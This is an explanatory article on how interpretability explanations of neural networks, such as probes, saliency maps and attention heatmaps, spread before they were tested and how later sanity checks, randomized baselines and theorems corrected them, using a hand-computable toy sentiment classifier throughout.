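# Interpretability explanations that spread before they were tested, and how they were corrected

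## What an explanation of a neural network claims, and how it can be wrong

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how a neural network computes its output from its input. Engineers choose a general form of calculation with many adjustable numbers, then run a training procedure that changes those numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples. Because no one writes the network's rules by hand, it may work very well without anyone knowing what rule those numbers implement. Since about 2013, researchers have offered intuitive accounts of that rule, such as that the network relies on certain pixels or that a particular neuron represents a particular concept. Several of these accounts were widely used before anyone checked them against the network's calculation.

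### A network small enough to check by hand

A sentiment classifier is a program that sorts reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Suppose a toy classifier, with numbers chosen so that anyone can redo the sums, receives the sentence "the film was not good".

It stores three numbers for each word: tone, negation and cinema. "Good" has tone 2, "bad" has tone −2, "not" has negation 1, "film" has cinema 1, and everything else is zero. The network first adds up the numbers of all the words, so that "the film was not good" becomes tone 2, negation 1, cinema 1. From these sums it computes two more numbers, in two units called A and B:

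A = max(0, tone − 2 × negation + 0 × cinema)

B = max(0, −tone + 2 × negation + 0 × cinema − 2)

Here max(0, …) turns any negative result into zero. The score is A + B − 1, and a score above zero means "favourable".

Each round of calculation is called a layer. The multipliers, such as the −2 in front of negation, are called weights. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they are the same for every sentence. The numbers the network computes for one sentence are its activations. In general, each layer's activations are a fixed function of the previous layer's activations, starting from the input. The toy has a handful of weights, while Llama-3.1-8B, a language model whose internals researchers often study, has about eight billion.

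| Sentence | Tone | Negation | Cinema | A | B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the film was good | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| the film was not good | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| the film was bad | −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| the film was not bad | −2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | +1 |
| the film was not | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Units A and B are there because "not" lowers the score when used with "good" and raises it when used with "bad". A network that added a fixed number of points for each word would get one of the two wrong.

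### Readable, used, carried out here

You can always tell from the toy network's cinema number after the first layer whether a review is about a film, so in one sense it is true that "the network knows that the review is about a film." But the network doesn't use this information to compute the score. Both weights on the cinema number are zero, so setting it to 1, 0 or 500 doesn't change the score.

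To show that a property is readable, a researcher usually trains a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input, and checks whether it predicts the property on new sentences. To show that the network uses the property, the researcher has to change it and check whether the output changes. Changing negation from 1 to 0 while the toy processes "the film was not good" moves the score from −1 to +1, so the toy uses negation.

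A claim that a particular part carries out a particular step needs still more evidence. It requires an intervention on the part itself, tests on a range of inputs, and some attempt to rule out other parts that could do the same thing. Suppose we copy A's value of 2 from the run on "the film was good" into the run on "the film was not good". The score rises to +1, so A seems to be where "not" takes effect. That is correct for this pair of sentences, but on "the film was not bad", A stays at zero and B handles the negation. A researcher who had tested only sentences containing "good" could have announced that A was the unit for negation, which is only half right.

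*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability claims into three levels taken from the theory of causation. Observations support claims about what occurs together. Interventions support claims about what changes the output, on average, over the inputs tested. Counterfactual claims, about what would have happened on a given input if some part of the network had been different, need further assumptions about what else stays fixed. Evidence for a claim at one level is not enough to support a claim at the next. In particular, showing that a part is enough to shift the output does not show that it is necessary, or that it is the only part that could.

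The field's usual wording blurs these rungs. Joshi and colleagues collected 185 claims from 50 papers and found that 53.5% could be read as stronger than their evidence, typically because a paper said "encodes" or "the circuit" when the experiment had shown something narrower. Language models labelled the claims, and people checked some of the labels. Treating stock phrases more leniently lowers the share to 47%. The figure measures how claims are worded, and Joshi and colleagues warn against citing it as proof that the findings are unreliable.

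*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) illustrates these distinctions in real language models. The researchers found a single direction in the activations (roughly, one weighted sum of them) that separates positive from negative words, so sentiment can be read from the activations. When they erased this direction while a model classified film reviews, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy, which is evidence that it uses the direction. They also identified parts involved in a simple made-up review task, tracing the work in the small model GPT-2 to nine attention heads, components that move information from one word's position to another's. Finally, they examined how negation changes the sentiment reading. In sentences such as "Don't doubt it", the reading at "doubt" starts out negative in the first layer and has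 usually turned positive by the tenth, though they tested only 27 examples.

Negation is another case where reading information from a model's layers reveals little about how the model uses it. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six open models pairs of prompts that differed only by a word like "not". In Llama-3.1-8B, they could detect the presence of "not" almost perfectly by layer 4. Yet the six models preferred the right answer on only 45% to 58% of the negated prompts, against 92% to 97% of the plain ones. One typical failure was "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". Adding "not" nearly always shifted the models' preference in the right direction, so they were not ignoring the word. But attention in later layers shifted the preference back towards the familiar association, often far enough that the model preferred the wrong answer. Switching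 that attention off raised accuracy on negated prompts to between 64% and 69%.

Zhou and colleagues also had two sensible stories about how a model gets from "not gas" to "solid". It might suppress whatever "gas" brings up, or it might construct a fresh representation of "not gas". Earlier work on the insides of language models had mostly favoured suppression. Interventions located the attention layers that mattered, and the researchers then looked at which words those layers promoted and demoted. Signs of construction turned up in more than 80% of examples and signs of suppression in more than 30%. So both stories were true, and the one with the better pedigree described the smaller effect. (The toy happens to do both as well: it suppresses "good" after "not", and has a unit that responds to "not bad".)

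Philosophers and engineers have tried to make use part of the definition of representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports Harding's criterion that a system represents something for a task only if it uses the information to perform that task. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) makes the same point: "Decodability is not use". It also says that when a test of use fails, the result is "not established" for the route tested, because the network may still use the property by another route.

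### Faithful and plausible

Most people would accept this false explanation of the toy's output: "The review says 'not good', and the classifier counted that phrase as criticism." No part of the network responds to "not good". The word "not" cancels the praise, so A and B are both zero and the score is −1, as it is whenever no praise gets through. "The film was shot in Rome" also leaves A and B at zero and gets the same −1, but anyone who believed the explanation would expect a sentence without an opinion to come out neutral.

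Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness its usual form. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". It can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, such as one shown to a judge who is weighing a predicted risk of reoffending.

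Jacovi and Goldberg base their practical advice on the point that people cannot tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful, since if they already understood the model they would not need one. User ratings therefore measure plausibility. Measuring whether explanations help users do their job is no better a test of faithfulness. To show why, they describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users learn to trust predictions with the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although none of the highlights show how the model reached its prediction.

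We can test whether the network behaves as the explanation implies. For an explanation that marks important words, the obvious test is to remove a word and see how the output changes. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, write the importance of word *i* as f(x) − f(x with word *i* set to zero), where f is the network's output. In the toy example, removing "not" gives −1 − (+1) = −2, a large effect, while removing "good" gives −1 − (−1) = 0. By this test, a faithful explanation of "the film was not good" would mark "not" and leave "good" blank, which many readers would think was a mistake. Bastings and Filippova argue that a developer trying to understand or repair a model should want this explanation anyway, because the model need not agree with human intuition.

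The removal test also has weaknesses. "The film was not" is hardly a sentence, so a real network may react to the oddity of the input rather than to the missing word. Giving each word a separate number also doesn't suit a case like this, because "not" matters here only when "good" is present. Word-by-word pictures assume that each word contributes independently, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out.

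Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation that fails such a test should be judged by how faithful it is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input, rather than simply accepted or thrown out. Every explanation leaves things out, so it will go wrong on some inputs, and a critic who looks for a counterexample can expect to find one. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) notes that if closeness to the network's workings were all that mattered, the most faithful explanation would be the network itself. Judging by degrees is a fair standard, under which neither a single counterexample nor a single good demonstration settles whether a method is sound. Researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure the degrees. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they still rely on stand-in tests that rest on different assumptions,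 and the results can vary by task and model.

### What an untrained network would show

A randomized baseline is an easy check that requires no theory of faithfulness. Researchers run the same analysis on a network that has learned nothing. If this yields an equally good explanation, the explanation is not evidence of what training taught the original network.

We can keep the toy network's word numbers but drop the added constant and give A and B random weights, such as 0.7, 1.1 and 0.4 for A and −0.3, 0.9 and 0.8 for B. For the four complete sentences in the table, in order, A + B is then 2.0, 4.0, 1.4 and 2.4. A probe with the rule "above 2.2" correctly separates the sentences containing "not" from the others. A researcher who saw only that result might well report that the layer had learned negation, although it has learned nothing. The working layer does worse on the same test. It gives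 identical activations for "not good" and "bad", so no probe on that layer could tell them apart, even though the working network's verdict depends on "not".

Real networks behave in a similar way. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) studied sentence encoders, networks that turn the stored numbers for each word into one long list for the whole sentence. They left the encoders' weights random and trained only a simple classifier on top. On a standard set of film-review sentences, the best random encoder reached 83.0%. Versions of InferSent, an encoder trained on human-labelled data, scored between 83.5% and 84.6%, and SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train, scored 82.9%. The word numbers did come from training, and SkipThought used an older set, so the comparison is not quite fair to it. Wieting and Kiela could still conclude that most of the performance came from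 the word numbers and little from the encoder.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning experiment on a dead fish, applies the check to BERT, a widely studied language model from Google. Probes for sentiment did better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but not reliably better than probes on 100 copies with random weights. The gap between the two did tend to widen in later layers. This comparison can be turned into a formal statistical test.

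Even with a result like this, the trained layers may contain the information. Much of what a probe finds is already present in the words and can still be recovered after random layers scramble it, so the comparison should measure how much the trained network adds. Randomizing the whole network measures what training adds overall, while keeping the numbers that represent each word and randomizing only the later layers measures what training those layers adds. If a method passes, training made a difference to its result, but the network may not use the property.

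### A word without an agreed meaning

All these tests can be applied only if someone has said what the explanation claims. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton complained that people mostly had not done so, and that papers kept calling models interpretable without defining the word. After reviewing the literature, Lipton concluded that the word was ill-defined and that claims made with it had a "quasi-scientific character". He rejected the alternative, that everyone agreed on the meaning but no one had written it down.

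Some authors wanted interpretability so that people could trust models, others to find causes in data or to check that decisions were fair. Some meant that a person could follow the model's whole calculation, others that each part had an intuitive meaning, and others that the model came with an explanation produced after the fact. A model can have one of these properties without the others. A linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, is often considered interpretable, but with thousands of inputs nobody can follow its calculation in their head. An explanation produced afterwards may be useful without revealing how the model works, and Lipton warned that developers who tune such explanations to satisfy people may end up with ones that are plausible but misleading. He proposed that anyone who claims a model is interpretable should choose a definition and show evidence that the model meets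 it.

The toy classifier shows why a vague claim is hard to refute. One example is the claim that the classifier "pays attention to the word 'good'". Deleting "good" from "the film was not good" leaves the score at −1, which suggests the claim is false. Replacing "good" with "bad" changes the score to +1, which suggests it is true. Both experiments are sound, but the claim is too vague to determine which one tests it, so a defender can always choose the interpretation that survived. The first experiment does refute the more specific claim that deleting "good" will change the score.

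The complaint has recurred since. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) recounts Leavitt and Morcos's argument that researchers often use heatmaps and visualizations to build intuition without making a claim that could turn out wrong. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) finds that interpretability still has no agreed formal definition. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to review 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found that 77% proposed a new method and 11% formally defined what explanations were meant to achieve. The model agreed with human readers on 88% of a small sample of answers, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between them is wide.

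Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that deep learning could succeed ahead of its theory because everyone could see accuracy improve on shared tasks. Explanations have no comparable measure of progress. About 56% of the papers in their survey claimed to test faithfulness, which is a real change from the situation Lipton described. But without an agreed definition of faithfulness, two papers can both report a faithful explanation while using the word differently.

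## Saliency maps, 2013 to 2024: convincing pictures and the tests they failed

A saliency map is an image that marks which pixels supposedly mattered for a network's prediction. Like highlighted words in a film review, it can be plausible without being faithful. Between 2013 and 2017, researchers proposed many ways to make these maps and judged them mostly by eye. In 2018, a group applied the randomized baseline to them and found that some of the best-looking maps hardly changed when random weights replaced the learned ones.

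### How the pictures became sharp

An image classifier computes a score for each class it knows, such as "dog", and picks the class with the highest score. If the score were a plain weighted sum of pixel values, the weights would show how much each pixel counted. A deep network's score is nothing like a weighted sum overall, but close to any one image a weighted sum approximates it, just as a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, built a map from this approximation. For an image I and a class c,

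S_c(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I

The gradient w lists how fast the score changes when each colour value of each pixel changes slightly. For each pixel, the map shows the largest absolute value of w across the three colours. Backpropagation computes all of w in one backward pass through the layers, from the score to the pixels.

The map shows only which pixels would change the score most if they were altered slightly. Simonyan and colleagues expected those pixels to lie on the object, and they had some evidence from a contest on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They used their maps to draw boxes around objects and, with five guesses allowed per image, got 46.4% of the test images wrong, against 29.9% for the winner. That is respectable for a network that was never given an object's location in training. But the result is evidence about where objects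 are, and only indirect evidence of what the network relies on.

Gradient maps look like static with a vague shape in it. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, got much cleaner pictures by changing the backward pass. Most units in these networks compute max(0, y), as A and B do in the toy classifier. Let R be the gradient that arrives at such a unit from the layer above. The two rules for passing it further down are:

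ordinary gradient: pass R on if y > 0, otherwise pass 0

Guided Backpropagation: pass R on if y > 0 and R > 0, otherwise pass 0

The extra condition discards every signal from units that lower the score. Springenberg and colleagues noted that the result is an "imputed" version of the gradient, not the true one. Their paper was mainly about whether image networks need a component called pooling. The advantage they gave for the new method was that it "produces sharper visualizations" than earlier ones.

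Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, had already noticed something odd about those sharp pictures. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, Guided Backpropagation drew nearly the same map whether they asked about the cat or the dog. Their own method works near the end of the network, in the last convolutional layer, where the activations still form a coarse grid over the image (14 by 14 in the networks they used). Each channel k of that layer is a grid A^k. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over the grid to get one weight per channel, α_k, and then draws

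L = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k)

The result is a blurry patch that does move from the cat to the dog. To get the detail back, they multiplied the patch pixel by pixel with the Guided Backpropagation map and called the product Guided Grad-CAM.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested their maps more seriously than most. They asked 43 online workers which of two objects a map depicted, and the workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation. In another study, 54 workers saw maps from two networks that had made the same correct prediction and rated which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to +2. They favoured the more accurate network by 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. So workers placed a good deal more trust in the better network even when they saw Guided Backpropagation maps, which barely distinguished one object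 from the other. The closest thing to a test of faithfulness compared the maps with the effect of covering patches of the image. The rank correlation with that effect was low for both methods, at 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

They also reported a case where a map was useful. A network trained to tell doctors from nurses did well on pictures from the search engine that had supplied its training data, but scored only 82% on a separate test. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hair, which suggested that the network was relying on gender. A count of the training pictures supported this hypothesis, as 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Retraining on a balanced set also supported it, raising accuracy to 90%.

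Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, worried about a different fault. Take a network with one input, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, so x is responsible for all of the change. But the curve is flat beyond x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero and a gradient map would leave x blank. Their method, Integrated Gradients, picks a neutral baseline x′, usually a black image, and adds up the gradients on the straight line from the baseline to the input:

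IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the example, the slope is 1 for half the path and 0 for the other half, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the full change in the output. The attributions for all inputs always add up to this change, F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

Sundararajan and colleagues argued from axioms because they could find no empirical test that separated a bad map from a badly behaved network. Covering pixels has the same drawback as deleting words, since the network may react to the oddity of the input. They argued that their axioms singled out Integrated Gradients, but others later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) recounts. That paper proves uniqueness from other sets of axioms, though even a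 unique method is only as informative as the axioms behind it.

By 2017, researchers openly judged saliency maps by eye. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) averaged the maps of many noisy copies of an image, which removes much of the visual noise. They wrote that no ground truth existed for a quantitative evaluation, so they judged the maps by looking at them, as in five earlier papers they listed. One of their two criteria was whether the highlights fell on the object and not the background. A map can meet that criterion by matching what the viewer expects, even when the network relies on the background. They also warned that the noise in a gradient map might accurately reflect what the network does, and that maps made by multiplying the gradient by the image may look sharp because of the image itself. If black is stored as zero, such a method can never highlight a black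 ball on a white background.

### Replacing the learned weights

Adebayo and colleagues presented *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* at the NIPS conference in 2018. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with random numbers, block by block, in 17 steps from the class scores down to the pixels. After each step they redrew the saliency maps and compared them with the originals. They did the same with smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and on small pictures of clothing.

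They used several measures to compare two maps. Rank correlation measures how closely the maps agree on the order of the pixels' importance, and they computed it both with and without the plus and minus signs. A structural similarity index compares local patterns of light and dark, and another measure compares the directions of edges. To check these measures, they compared gradient maps for 50 images against pure noise, and every average was close to zero.

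| Method | What it does to the gradient | After the weights become random |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | nothing | changes at once and looks like noise |
| Grad-CAM | averages it over a late layer's grid | changes |
| Guided Backpropagation | drops negative signals on the way back | looks almost the same |
| Guided Grad-CAM | multiplies the two maps above | looks almost the same |
| Integrated Gradients | sums it from a baseline and multiplies by the input | still shows the object's outline |

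One example used a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the hand. Guided Backpropagation produced a crisp picture of the bones for the trained network and a virtually indistinguishable one for a network with completely random weights, so a doctor would have had good reason to find either picture convincing.

In a companion test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7, and trained networks until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess the labels of new images. If its saliency maps match those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps cannot reflect the real relation between images and labels.

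Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing maps to the output of an edge detector, a routine that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network, and found the two strikingly alike. They also worked out why this could happen in a network with one small filter that slides over the image. In such a network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which neighbouring units are active. In a region of even brightness, the same units are active everywhere, so the map is flat. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, so the map shows a line, whatever the filter is.

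The three reviewers, whose reports NIPS published, liked the idea more than the evidence. The first gave the paper a 7 but would not have argued strongly against rejecting it. This reviewer also suspected a programming mistake, because the Guided Grad-CAM maps appeared identical, pixel for pixel, to the Guided Backpropagation maps. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by a different map, so the results should not match. The second reviewer rated the paper marginally below acceptance, objecting that it relied on visual inspection, a method it warned against, to show the likeness to edge detectors. The reviewer added that some likeness is unsurprising because networks process edges too. The third raised the score to 8 after the reply.

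Several of the reviewers' doubts reappeared in later research. The third reviewer noted that the same features may help a network both memorize and classify an image, in which case similar maps after label shuffling would prove little. The same reviewer blamed the surviving outlines in Integrated Gradients on the multiplication by the input, which gives black pixels a special role. The first reviewer observed that the test can expose bad explanations but cannot identify good ones.

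### Why Guided Backpropagation redraws the image

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) helps explain why Guided Backpropagation fails tests on images. It proves that in a simple random network with enough filters, the method approximately returns the input image, whichever class is being explained.

A small example shows why. The image has two pixels, (1, 0), and the network has many copies of four filters: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). A unit switches on only if its filter matches the image, so only the copies of (1, 1) and (1, −1) are on. Each copy connects to the class score through a random weight. The ordinary gradient adds up the active filters times these weights, and the positive and negative weights largely cancel, leaving noise. Guided Backpropagation keeps only the positive weights, so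 it adds up roughly equal amounts of (1, 1) and (1, −1). The sum points along (1, 0), which is the image, even though the calculation uses nothing learned and nothing about the class.

Image networks are prone to this effect because each filter covers only a small patch, and far fewer random filters are enough to span the possible directions of a small patch than those of a whole photograph. Nie and colleagues confirmed this in an experiment where a random network with 64 patch-sized filters gave a better picture than one with 70,000 units that each covered the entire image.

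A trained network's early filters respond to edges and textures, so patches without them drop out of the Guided Backpropagation map and the background fades. Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers of VGG-16, a standard image classifier, and randomized only the final layers, which decide between the classes. The map stayed the same as in the fully trained network. Nie and colleagues also altered a picture of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed. The Guided Backpropagation map therefore carries some information about training, which may be why Selvaraju's workers could use it to pick out the better network, but almost none about why the network chose one class over another.

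Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found the same insensitivity in a wider family of methods. Several methods replace the gradient with a "relevance" score, which they pass back through the layers by their own rules. When these rules keep only positive contributions, as they often do, each layer multiplies the relevance by a table of non-negative numbers. Multiplying by many such tables produces nearly the same pattern whatever the starting scores. For example, if every layer uses the table with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), a starting score of (1, 0) for "cat" becomes (41, 40) after four layers, and (0, 1) for "dog" becomes (40, 41). Drawn as pictures, the two results would be indistinguishable. As the number of layers grows, the starting scores come to affect only the overall brightness, which the software rescales anyway.

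In VGG-16, one popular version of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation gave nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Of the modified methods that Sixt and colleagues tested, only DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative contributions mix, avoided this problem. Guided Backpropagation fails for the separate reason that Nie and colleagues gave. Other researchers had used the same version of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation to locate signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

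### Removing the pixels and retraining

A map can pass the randomization test and still mark pixels that do not matter. The direct test is to delete the marked pixels. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) found a way to do this without giving a network unfamiliar images. They ranked the pixels of every image with a saliency method, replaced the top-ranked share with a uniform value in both the training and test images, and trained a new network from scratch. Because the new network was trained on such images, a fall in accuracy means that the missing pixels held information.

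The methods' rankings needed to be compared with random choice. Photographs are so redundant that a new ImageNet network still reached 63.53% accuracy after 90% of the pixels were deleted at random, compared with 76.68% on intact images. Deleting the pixels ranked highest by the gradient, Guided Backpropagation or Integrated Gradients reduced accuracy no more than deleting pixels at random. The three methods still did no better than random choice with ordinary SmoothGrad averaging. Two variants did clearly beat it, one that squares the noisy maps before averaging them and one that takes their variance.

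This is strong evidence against using the maps to find the informative pixels in a set of images. It is weaker evidence that the maps are unfaithful to the original network, because the retrained network is a different one. Suppose two pixels always carry the same information and the original network uses only the left one. A perfectly faithful map marks the left pixel. When the test deletes that pixel and retrains, the new network uses the right pixel with no loss of accuracy, so the faithful map fails the test.

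### Objections to the randomization test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, re-examined the original experiment and argued that the task itself could make two maps look alike. In images of handwritten digits, for instance, nearly everything that varies lies on the strokes, so very different networks may respond to the same pixels, and their correct maps would be similar. They built simple tasks to separate the effect of the task from that of the method, and found that the original tasks may have caused some of the failures.

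*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) raised two objections to the test. First, randomizing from the top down leaves the lower layers intact for most of the experiment. Units with large activations there keep them and will probably still contribute strongly to the output, even through random weights above them, so a faithful map should change only to a limited extent. Second, maps of unrelated noise differ every time, so they score very well on a test that rewards change, and ranking methods by this test could put a worthless one first.

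How Integrated Gradients responds to randomizing a model's weights depends on one factor in its formula, the multiplier (x_i − x′_i). *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) compared its maps with and without that multiplier. On Inception, the maps with the multiplier kept the outline of the picture as more of the weights were randomized, while those without it turned to noise after about three steps. Structural similarity was roughly half as high without the multiplier. Rank correlation was already near zero for both versions when only the last layer was random. The same map can therefore count as unchanged or completely changed depending on the measure, and visual impressions match the measure that responds to outlines.

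They then repeated the test on BERT, fine-tuned to judge film reviews, and the maps changed with or without the multiplier. The numbers that represent a word have no outline that could show up in the map, and the software sums them into one score per word, so positive and negative parts tend to cancel. Most of these experiments used one example or ten, but the formula shows the mechanism, and their advice to compare both versions is easy to follow.

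Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) partly defended Guided Backpropagation in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They proved the image-recovery result under milder assumptions and extended it to a family of methods that includes Layer-wise Relevance Propagation. On their account, the maps show the part of the input that gets through the network's active units, not how much each pixel counted. Random weights also let the input through, so they don't see surviving randomization as a fault. They use the maps, for example, to follow how the information changes from layer to layer. This defence is coherent, but it gives up the original claim, and someone who wants to know why a network answered "cat" and not "dog" still needs a map that depends on the answer.

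The 2018 result now supports a narrower claim than the slogan that saliency maps are edge detectors. Guided Backpropagation does not explain why a network chooses one class over another. This conclusion no longer depends on the randomization test, because the maps also stay the same when researchers ask about another class or fool the network, as the mathematics predicts. Integrated Gradients fails the test on images when the maps are judged by eye, because of its input multiplier. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, which shows only that they depend on the weights. Researchers later applied the same randomized baseline to sparse autoencoders. Guided Backpropagation remained in use, for instance in *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023).

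### Chest X-rays

Saliency maps of medical images could be checked against a radiologist's outline of the disease, which the photographs lacked. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods on two sets of chest X-rays. They measured how well the maps located a collapsed lung or pneumonia, whether the maps changed when the network's weights were random, and whether they stayed the same when the researchers retrained the network or used another design. Every method failed at least one of these tests.

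For collapsed lungs, the maps scored between 0.024 and 0.224 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while a network trained specifically to outline the condition scored 0.404. For pneumonia, the maps scored between 0.160 and 0.519, and the specially trained network scored 0.596. The best map for pneumonia came fairly close to that network, so how well the maps perform depends on the disease as well as the method.

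*Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven methods with radiologists on ten conditions. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but all seven located disease significantly worse than the human benchmark. The gap was widest for small findings and those with complicated shapes, roughly as one would expect given Grad-CAM's coarse grid.

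Both studies show that doctors should not use these maps to locate disease, but they don't establish whether the maps faithfully show what the network relies on. If a network detected collapsed lungs by the drainage tube that doctors insert to treat them, a faithful map would highlight the tube. The scoring would count this as an error, even though the map had correctly shown what the network used. Sundararajan and colleagues had made the same point about scoring maps against boxes drawn around objects, using the example of a butterfly that the network recognized partly by the leaf it sat on.

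### What an attribution cannot reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a limit on what users can infer about a model from any method in an important group. Their theorem has four assumptions. The method is complete, meaning that its attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear, meaning that the attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of their attributions. The possible models are varied enough to change freely near the input and compensate elsewhere, as networks built from max(0, …) units can. The user must infer the model's behaviour from the attributions alone, with a rule that works for every model in the class. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. SHAP is a widely used method based on a rule from game theory for sharing out gains.

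Under these assumptions, no rule for reading the attributions is guaranteed to beat guessing about how the model behaves near the input. With a single input the argument fits in a few lines. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2, and compare two models:

f(x) = x/2

g(x) = min(x, 3 − x)

Both f and g equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness forces the attribution to be 1 in both cases. But if x rises slightly above 2, f goes up and g goes down. A loan applicant who read the attribution of 1 as "more of this helps" would be right about f and wrong about g, and couldn't tell from the attribution which case applied.

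The theorem covers the worst case and does not show that trained networks usually behave like g. A user who knows that a model is nearly linear can safely infer more from the attribution. The theorem also does not cover methods that are not complete, such as the plain gradient. That gradient is ½ for f and −1 for g, so in this example the noisy 2013 method gives the right answer, which its more principled successor fails to do. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users decide what they want to know and then test the model directly, which here only requires computing f(2.1) and g(2.1).

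*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many of the known failures to choices that papers leave unstated, and sets out what they should report. Integrated Gradients gives different results for different baselines, so its maps can't be interpreted unless the baseline is stated. Methods that cover up or replace parts of the input may depend on images the network would never encounter. Gradient maps miss features in the flat regions that Sundararajan and colleagues described. The paper also lists Guided Backpropagation as an example of a method that changes the backward rule and fails the sanity check. On this view, a map measures one exact property of a network, and most of the problems began when people took it to measure a different one.

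## Attention weights as explanations, 2014 to 2026

Many language networks use attention weights, which sum to one and set how much information the network takes from each input position. Researchers have to compute a saliency map after the fact, but attention weights are already in the network, and they look like an explanation. In 2014 researchers began drawing them as heatmaps, and within a few years they were presenting the heatmaps as the reasons for a prediction. The first systematic tests, in 2019, set off a dispute partly about how networks behave and partly about what counts as an explanation.

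### How a network computes the weights

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, introduced attention to solve a problem in translation. Earlier networks squeezed the whole source sentence into one list of numbers of fixed length, and their translations got much worse as sentences got longer. Bahdanau and colleagues kept a separate list for each source word and had the network make a fresh mixture of these lists for each word of the translation. For output word i and source word j, the calculation is

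e_ij = a(s_(i−1), h_j)

α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)

c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j

Here h_j is the list of activations at source word j, s_(i−1) is the current state of the part that produces the translation, and a is a small trained network that scores how well the two match. The second line turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to one. The mixture c_i helps determine the next word.

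A classifier needs only one mixture for the whole text. Suppose it gives the words "a dull film" the scores 0, 2.08 and 0. The exponentials are 1, 8 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives the weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If each word's activation is a single number for tone, say 0, −2 and 0, the mixture is −1.6. The classifier then computes 1/(1 + e^1.6), which gives a probability of 0.17 that the review is favourable. A heatmap would colour "dull" darkest, correctly here. If we swap the weights of "dull" and "film", the mixture becomes −0.2 and the probability rises to 0.45.

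### From alignments to reasons

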